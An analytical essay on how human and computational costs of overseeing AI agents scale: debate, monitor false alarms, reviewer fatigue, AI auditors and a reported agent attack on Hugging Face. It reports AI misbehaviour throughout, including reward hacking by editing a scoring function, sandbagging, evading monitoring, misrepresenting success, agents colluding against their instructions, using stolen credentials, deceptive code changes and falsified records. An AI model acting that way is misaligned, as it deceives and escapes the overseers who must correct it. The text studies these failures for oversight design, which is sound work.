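Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also needed more training steps and a limit of 150 words or fewer on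 each critique, because longer critiques let the critic win almost every time.

The largest recent test with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It involved 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. With two possible answers, 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it multiplies the human effort per question. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

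None of these experiments measured how human effort grows with the size of the task. Carro and colleagues' judges read whole debates of about 600 words instead of checking one disputed step. We still don't know whether human effort grows logarithmically in debates between real language models, as it does in the theorems.

### When the overseer falls further behind

The theorems allow for larger tasks, but in practice the debaters may also become more capable while the judge does not. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures this capability gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times as often as the opponent.

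A large gap can be divided into steps, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them have to. Suppose a 400-point step succeeds 30% of the time, a 200-point step 60% and a 100-point step 75%. Two steps then have a 36% chance of crossing the 400 points and four have a 32% chance, so two steps are best in this invented example. Engels calculates the best number of steps for several games.

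Even with this method, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeded only 51.7% of the time in debate. The rates were 13.5% in Mafia, a game about finding hidden opponents, 10.0% in a test of finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. Debate did clearly better than the other three, but it still failed about half the time, so it can't be the only safeguard.

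More debate can make up for some weakness in the judge. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. When the first debater was allowed to reply to the critic, the trained model was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Extra AI computation thus replaced some of the judge's ability, but both sides also used aggressive language and bluffs more often.

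### Multiplying by the number of sessions

The theorems limit human effort per question, so the total still grows with V. If the company held a debate for each of its million daily sessions, and a person took ten minutes to judge each one, the total human time would be the same as for reviewing every session without debate. Debate saves time only when checking an answer directly would take longer than ten minutes. For a task that would take a reviewer eight hours, debate would cut the work by a factor of 48, but total hours would still grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

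Training is supposed to remove this factor. People judge a sample of debates during training, and the system learns to give answers that would survive a debate. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a second model to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. In the 2023 proposal, the system still debates after training, but no person judges the debate, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

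Suppose people judged 100,000 debates for ten minutes each while the company trained a new version of its agent. If that version then handled 30 million sessions in a month, human effort would come to two seconds per session, or a fifth of a second at ten times the volume. If Bob kept checking every session, computation would still grow with V, as it does with a text monitor.

The figure of 100,000 is only an assumption. The theorems describe debaters who already play well, and they don't give the number of judged debates needed to train them.

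Some wrong answers would also remain, and their number would grow with V. Prover-estimator debate guarantees that Alice answers correctly on all but a fraction 5ε of questions like those in training. To allow one wrong answer in 100,000, ε would have to be 2 in a million. The bound on the debaters' computation grows with 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, so cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would take up to a million times as much computation. If customers began to ask different kinds of questions, the guarantee would no longer apply, and people would have to judge new debates.

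## How much human review does an automated monitor create?

An automated monitor can check every session and flag the suspicious ones for people to review. Debate can help people judge a difficult session faster, but it doesn't identify which of a million sessions to review. The hours people spend on review depend on how many sessions the monitor flags, and when violations are rare, nearly all the flagged sessions are harmless.

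### Counting the flags

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of violations that the monitor flags) and f the false-alarm rate. The number of flagged sessions is:

flags = V × (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose the company's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags nine of the day's ten real incidents and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers work about 1,670 hours a day, or 209 eight-hour shifts, which is about 185 hours for each of the nine incidents found.

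Some improvements reduce this work much more than others:

| Change | Flags a day | Real incidents flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,009 | 9 | 1,668 |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 10,010 | 10 | 1,668 |
| Incidents become ten times rarer | 10,001 | 0.9 | 1,667 |
| Each review takes 5 minutes | 10,009 | 9 | 834 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 168 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 18 |

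Lowering the false-alarm rate saves the most reviewers' time. Perfect detection would find one more incident a day for almost no extra review, which could be well worth it if incidents do serious harm. Making the agent ten times safer would save reviewers only about an hour a day, because they spend nearly all their time on harmless sessions.

### The base-rate fallacy

Only about one flag in 1,100 is real, even though a monitor with these error rates sounds accurate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates why with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a million people include 100 who are sick and 999,900 who are healthy. The test is positive for 99 of the sick people and 9,999 of the healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has only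 about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and put that chance at 99%.

Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the share falls to 58%. If it detects every intrusion but its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2%.

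The same arithmetic can make a poor monitor look good. Of the roughly 990,000 sessions that the company's monitor doesn't flag, only one contains an incident. But 99.999% of all sessions are clean, so a monitor that never flagged anything would also have a very low rate of incidents among its unflagged sessions.

### A test of AI auditors

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson tested how well language models find misbehaviour in agents' logs. They reran an experiment by METR (2025), which had collected 10,919 logs of agents working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of these and judged 1,014 to be harmless. The rest included 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. Most examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their work.

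Hall and Thompson used two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work always passed.

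OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 98% detection of reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of flags are real. With a 5% false-alarm rate, those figures imply a base rate of about 3%. METR warns that the share of bad logs in its collection is not a meaningful base rate, partly because its staff went looking for suspicious runs.

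At the company's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same auditor would flag 9.8 real incidents and 50,000 harmless sessions a day. Only one flag in about 5,100 would be real, and the reviews would take 8,300 hours a day. To get back to three false alarms for every two real incidents flagged, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 15 in a million.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested don't seem a feasible way to catch nearly every case. To make the estimate, a company subtracts the expected false alarms from the total number of flags. At a base rate of 3%, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate hardly matters. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a company that assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% when the true rate was 5.01% would overestimate incidents more than tenfold.

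The company's base rate is an assumption, and some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than it implies. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in around another 2%. If 2% of the company's sessions contained a violation, its original monitor would flag 18,000 real violations and 9,800 harmless sessions a day. Reviewing each day's flags would take about 4,600 hours, mostly spent on real violations, so cutting false alarms would reduce review time much less than making the agent misbehave less often.

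### Do reviewers stay alert?

All these figures assume that a reviewer judges the last flag of the day as well as the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people don't, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves one routine request after another stops reading closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent also lose the skills they need to judge it. The paper builds on Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

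The company's reviewers would have little to keep them alert. Each could check 48 flags in an eight-hour shift and would see a real incident about once in 23 shifts. Axelsson expected operators to ignore alarms even when a much larger share of them were real. He took studies of power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false.

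Mitchell and colleagues present an argument and review earlier research, but they report no new experiment. The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that, in its manual mode, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

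Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own code. The testers were also trying to finish a task. The company's reviewers would have ten minutes per flag and no other job, so they would probably do better than the testers. But if they recognised only half of the incidents they saw, they would find four or five a day in their 1,670 hours, instead of nine. If they recognised 5%, they would find one every two days.

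Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long plan. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether users will adapt, because it measured attention within a session rather than over months of practice.

Employers can counteract reviewers' fatigue, but this adds to the hours they pay for. The measures Mitchell and colleagues suggest include breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that test whether a reviewer is paying attention. A ten-minute break in every hour would raise the company's paid reviewing time from 1,670 hours a day to about 2,000. Planting 200 known violations a day would add only 33 hours, and each reviewer would then see a violation about once a shift.

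### Ways to review less

A second monitor can dismiss many false alarms before a person sees them, as in the cascades that pass doubtful sessions to a larger model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a two-stage classifier. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The second stage reasoned about the flagged actions and reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a test of only 52 such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

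Those rates are per action, so if the agent took 100 checked actions in each session and the errors were independent, a third of all sessions would contain at least one false alarm. If the rates applied to whole sessions instead, the second stage would cut the company's review from about 14,200 hours a day to 670 and miss about one more incident.

Claude Code avoids most of this review by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. It falls back on human approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each session had 100 independent checks, about six sessions in a million would have three false alarms in a row. But an agent may well try something similar after a block, so the checks may not be independent. If each block had a 50% chance of leading to another, nearly 100,000 sessions a day would need human approval. This approach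 works only for actions that software can stop in time, not for a misleading answer that a customer has already read.

A more capable monitor may raise fewer false alarms. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable model was better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. But the study's main criterion for success allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. If a tenth of the company's sessions were honest failures, a monitor that met this criterion could still raise up to 20,000 false alarms a day.

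Reviewers can also handle similar flags together. Suppose the 10,000 daily flags fall into 500 groups, each with a common cause, such as a harmless phrase in one customer's instructions that the monitor wrongly flags. If reviewers read three sessions from each group, they need 250 hours instead of 1,670. If ten times as many sessions produced only twice as many groups, review time would only double. But sessions can look alike without having the same cause, so reviewers can miss a real incident. If one is grouped with 1,000 false alarms, reviewers who read three sessions at random have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

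Grouping can reveal violations as well as save time. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that a monitor that judges each log separately misses failures visible only across several logs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a related method for break-ins, in which the operator follows a waiting-time policy instead of acting on every signal. For example, the company could wait to act until the monitor had flagged two sessions in a row from the same customer. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 1% of sessions to 0.01% of pairs. The monitor would still catch 81% of the pairs in which both sessions contained a violation, but the company would miss isolated violations and react later to repeated ones.

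Finally, the company can reserve human approval for a short list of dangerous actions. For example, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending private data outside, so users have to leave auto mode or run such a command themselves. If 0.1% of the company's sessions involved a listed action and each approval took two minutes, approvals would take 33 hours a day. That time would still grow in proportion to V, but from a low starting point. If customers approved their own agents' actions, the company wouldn't pay for that time, and adding customers wouldn't increase any one customer's workload.

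People may also be more attentive when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Part of that difference must reflect taste, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

### When human cost stays flat

All of these methods can lower the number of reviews per session, but V can keep growing after the company has adopted them. For the total to stay flat, the false-alarm rate has to fall in proportion to V, and the number of real violations must not grow. With a detection rate of 90%, the number of flags a day would be:

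| Sessions a day | False-alarm rate stays at 1% | False-alarm rate falls in proportion to V | Same, with ten violations a day at any volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,009 | 10,009 | 10,009 |
| 10 million | 100,089 | 10,090 | 10,009 |
| 100 million | 1,000,890 | 10,900 | 10,009 |
| 1 billion | 10,008,900 | 19,000 | 10,009 |

In the first two columns of flags, the base rate stays at 1 in 100,000. Most flags are false alarms at first, so a falling false-alarm rate keeps the total almost flat up to 100 million sessions. At a billion sessions, the monitor flags 9,000 real violations, which nearly double the work and probably take longer to review than false alarms do.

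Anthropic's second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 21, which would offset a 21-fold rise in volume. To offset another 21-fold rise, the company would need to cut its false-alarm rate by the same factor again, to about 1 in 44,000.

Keeping the number of violations constant is just as demanding, because an agent that handles ten times as many sessions has to break the rules a tenth as often per session. Agents do seem to be improving. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But users may give better agents harder work and more access, which creates new ways to break the rules.

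The company could instead fix the amount of review and have people read only the 10,000 most suspicious sessions each day. As V grew, review hours would stay the same, but the monitor would have to apply a stricter threshold and would miss a larger share of the violations. The company would need to audit random unflagged sessions to estimate how many it was missing.

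## What has monitoring cost in practice?

Few organisations have published what they spend on monitoring, and the public figures come from very different kinds of work. OpenAI has described live monitoring of its own coding agents, and Anthropic has priced a tool that summarises its traffic. There are also figures for two searches that began only after agents had misbehaved.

### Live monitoring at OpenAI

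AI developers use agents for their own programming and research, where a misaligned agent could do a lot of damage. The usual precaution, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, is a text monitor that flags activity for human reviewers.

In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI employee writes that the company monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a language model, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time. The monitor checks everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, for signs of misalignment. The more severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

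According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor, and none reached the highest severity level.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there were about 200,000 sessions a day and one moderate alert per 30,000 sessions. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts over five months. On the same traffic, a monitor with the worked example's 1% false-alarm rate would have raised 300,000 flags, which would take 50,000 hours to review. Human review can evidently be a very small part of the cost at a real company.

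The low number of alerts doesn't show that the monitor is accurate, because a monitor with a strict threshold would also raise few alerts. OpenAI's evidence about missed cases is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. One reader of the post objected that this is a low bar, which seems right because employees report only what they notice.

The post gives no bill, but Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* has prices for comparable monitors. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, quotes them per grade, where a grade rates severity from 1 to 10. If the company in the example bought one grade per session, it would pay:

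| Monitor | Price per grade | Cost of 1 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 | $44,000 |
| Sonnet 5 | $0.19 | $190,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 | $0.34 | $340,000 |
| Opus 4.8 | $0.42 | $420,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | $0.89 | $890,000 |

M, R and V are the same in every row, but the last bill is 20 times the first. At these prices, monitoring 30 million sessions would cost between $1.3 million and $27 million. OpenAI's true cost could fall outside this range, because the company runs its own models instead of paying list prices, and its sessions may be longer or shorter than the transcripts Apollo Research graded. OpenAI also checks each session several times with different monitors, some of which are older models.

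Using older models doesn't necessarily save money. One reader of the post suggested that older models would be cheap to add, but another replied that GPT-4 costs more per token than the later GPT-5 models. The estimated monetary cost of monitoring can therefore fall from one generation of monitors to the next, even as the monitors become more capable.

Monitoring misses the last 0.1% of coding traffic, which comes mostly from bespoke or local setups. For 30 million sessions, that is 30,000 unread sessions, and grading them would cost about $27,000 even with the most expensive option in the table. The obstacle is presumably the engineering work of connecting each setup, which depends on the number of setups and hardly at all on V.

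For sessions that are already connected, the computing bill depends mainly on V multiplied by the price of the monitor and the number of times it reads each session. R is unlikely to matter much, because OpenAI lists fewer than ten kinds of misbehaviour that its monitors look for, such as deception, sabotage and destructive behaviour.

### Summarising traffic

Anthropic built a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find out what people use Claude for, without checking conversations against a rule. A small model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a larger model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. This costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

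At that price, summarising the company's million daily sessions would cost $490 a day if they were as long as ordinary chats. But an agent session is 50,000 tokens long. If the chats averaged 1,000 tokens, reading 50 times as much text would raise the cost to about $24,000 a day, roughly half the price of Apollo Research's cheapest monitor.

Most of the reading happens in the first step, and the later steps handle only short summaries, so the cost grows with V and with session length. Further questions add little to the cost as long as the summaries contain the answers.

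Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses a related method, hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each part of a long transcript, then summarises the summaries, and repeats this until the result is short enough for a person to read. If the model writes 1,000 tokens about each 50,000-token stretch of a 5-million-token transcript, the second round has only 100,000 tokens to read, 2% as many as the first. Human reading time falls from weeks to minutes, but the model still uses slightly more computation than one full reading would take.

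If the first round leaves out a detail, the second cannot recover it. The result therefore depends on 100 small summaries that a reviewer will probably never open.

### Investigating one week of agent activity

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking an internal cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages that week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

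Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, such as which models took part, how their reasoning changed and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that they used $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

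Dividing the whole bill among the transcripts gives a cost of about $308 each. The company in the example produces 1,300 sessions every two minutes, so the number of sessions can't explain the cost. The length of the transcripts explains much of it, since most were many millions of tokens long. A transcript of 5 million tokens contains as much text as 100 of the company's sessions, so at that length the cost is about $3 per 50,000 tokens. That is still more than three times the price of Apollo Research's most expensive grade, though a grade may cover a different amount of text.

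The investigators also needed more than one verdict per transcript. To reconstruct who had organised what, they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and forward to the agents that read them. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work, and they often ran large nested trees of further agents. Answering a new question usually required searching the same text again.

OpenAI at first limited the investigators to processing 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading all of them once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. Spending more money would not have made the reading faster under the first limit.

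At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than 160 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. METR writes that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

Checking whether the transcripts were complete took little work despite the size of the archive. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. As in discovery sampling, a sample of 100 would have been about as informative if the agents had sent 70 million messages.

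### What rechecking adds

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, said the AI analysis was "often missing key details", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

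GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent being analysed. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, but this made the account less accurate. The review suggested that, since other agents had approved the change, the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

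METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately understated the behaviour, but it could not rule out deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for an impartial analysis, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were built on it.

METR doesn't give a separate cost for rechecking, but its total suggests that repeating the whole analysis would cost roughly another $400,000, and repeating a random tenth roughly $40,000. The smaller check could measure how often the two analyses disagree, but it would leave mistakes in the other nine-tenths uncorrected. Neither check would help much if the second reader made the same mistakes as the first, as often happens when both are copies of one model.

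Checking a finding against the original transcript uses almost no computation but takes a person a lot of time. If the report had relied on 200 findings and each took an hour to trace, checking them all would have taken 200 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could, but they write that they had to defer to the AI agents to a substantial extent.

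Automated searches also missed cases. A search for transcripts containing deliberately falsified records found 96, about 7% of the total. The investigators already knew of several cases it had missed, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. A list of known cases is useful because, without one, the 96 could be mistaken for a complete count.

Fortune concluded from Greenblatt's remarks that monitoring agents' chains of thought may be a weak defence. The investigation is limited evidence for that, because its AI agents had a task that a good monitor could fail. They had to explain how hundreds of other agents had worked together over several days, whereas a live monitor only has to notice that one agent is doing something it shouldn't.

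### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI's search of its records is far larger. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. It uses AI to look for cases where its models changed websites or gained access to login credentials. By early October it had contacted more than 100 organisations, though a notification doesn't mean an agent got into their systems.

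Each day of the search adds one cent per gigabyte to the cost. A 30-day search would cost $15 million, or 30 cents per gigabyte, and a 90-day search would cost $45 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet know the search's duration.

A language model almost certainly isn't reading all of the data. Plain text takes about four bytes per token, so 50 petabytes of text would be 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Even at ten cents per million tokens, reading them once would cost $1.25 billion, or nearly seven years of a $500,000 daily budget. Either most of the data isn't text, or ordinary software discards most of it before a language model reads the rest.

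The question allows such filtering because, as with the rule about sending files, software can first pick out the relevant records, here those in which an agent contacted an outside website or used a password. Software couldn't do the same in a search for every conversation in which an agent had misled someone. This cost depends on the amount of stored data and on the wording of the question, which determines how much of that data needs an expensive reading.

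Here are the bills side by side:

| Case | Amount examined | Bill | Cost per unit | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's live monitoring | Tens of millions of sessions in five months | Not published | $0.044 to $0.89 per grade at Apollo Research's prices | V and the choice of monitor |
| Clio | 100,000 conversations | $49 | $0.0005 per conversation | V and length |
| METR's investigation | 1,300 transcripts, 70,000 messages and files | $400,000 | $308 per transcript | Length and number of questions |
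| OpenAI's search of old records | 50 million gigabytes | Over $500,000 a day | 1 cent per gigabyte for each day of searching | Amount of stored data |

METR's cost per transcript is about 600,000 times Clio's cost per conversation, so neither figure is a reliable general estimate of the cost of reading a session. METR's figure also excludes the salaries of the three investigators and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed in some depth.

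### Checking at the time or searching later

A company pays for live monitoring every day but pays for a search only after an incident. With Apollo Research's cheapest monitor, the company in the example would pay about $16 million a year, as much as 32 days of searching at $500,000 a day. With the most expensive monitor, it would pay $325 million a year, as much as 650 days of searching. On price alone, cheap monitoring pays for itself if it prevents one month-long search a year, but expensive monitoring almost never pays for itself.

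That comparison leaves out the harm. In June, an agent gained access to non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. Kitson reports that the enormous amount of data OpenAI had to examine delayed the notification. A live monitor could have sent an alert while the agent was still working.

A live monitor, however, only checks for what it was set up to detect. One that checks each session separately would not have shown how hundreds of agents divided up their work, and nobody had thought to look for that before July. Investigators can use an archive to answer new questions, but they may have to reread all of it for each one.

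Stored summaries can make the later search cheaper. If the company kept 500 tokens about each session, a month of summaries would come to 15 billion tokens, 1% of the full text. Investigators could search those first and open only the sessions that looked relevant. They would miss anything the summaries left out, so the company would still need the full logs. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes of logs costs $1 million a month.

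Some evidence is also lost before a search begins. Most transcripts OpenAI gave METR lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Outside auditors therefore can't recover its activations and apply a new probe to what the agents did in July.

METR wants AI companies to combine the two approaches by logging incidents systematically and investigating only the most serious ones in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. The cost of logging then grows with V, while the cost of investigations grows with the number of serious incidents and the length of their transcripts.

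### How much activity do companies monitor?

These per-session costs apply only to monitored sessions. OpenAI's 99.9% figure refers to internal coding traffic, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that the monitors did not run on. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that before the incident, the company had monitored many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. "A significant majority" sounds weaker than 99.9%, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the two figures measure the same thing.

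Even an exact percentage depends on whether it counts sessions or tokens. If the company monitors 999,000 sessions of 50,000 tokens each and misses 1,000 sessions of 5 million tokens each, it has covered 99.9% of its sessions but only 91% of its tokens. The longest sessions may also be the riskiest. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages the longer they could work on their task.

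OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use in which the model has tools. Capability therefore affects the cost through company policy, because a model that crosses the threshold adds to the number of sessions that must be monitored, even if the price of monitoring each session stays the same. OpenAI says it is using significantly more computation on monitoring as a result, but gives no figure.

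A cascade lowers the cost of this extension. The first check in OpenAI's newer system is a set of probes that run on every token, according to *Rogue AI agents*.

The new rules also create costs that per-session prices leave out. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, even if no alerts come, though staff on call at home would cost less. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A false alarm could then cost far more than ten minutes of a reviewer's time. If the paused run used 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every hour of delay would waste $20,000.

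Küsters doubts that any of this offers much practical protection. He argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting a problem in one session is different from running an alert system across millions. OpenAI's coding agents triggered about 1,000 alerts in five months, which is manageable and so is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Acting on alerts seems to be the harder part. A security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack, and OpenAI writes that its staff traced the activity to a test run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

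OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The estimate is good evidence that monitoring the test would have been worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of incident.
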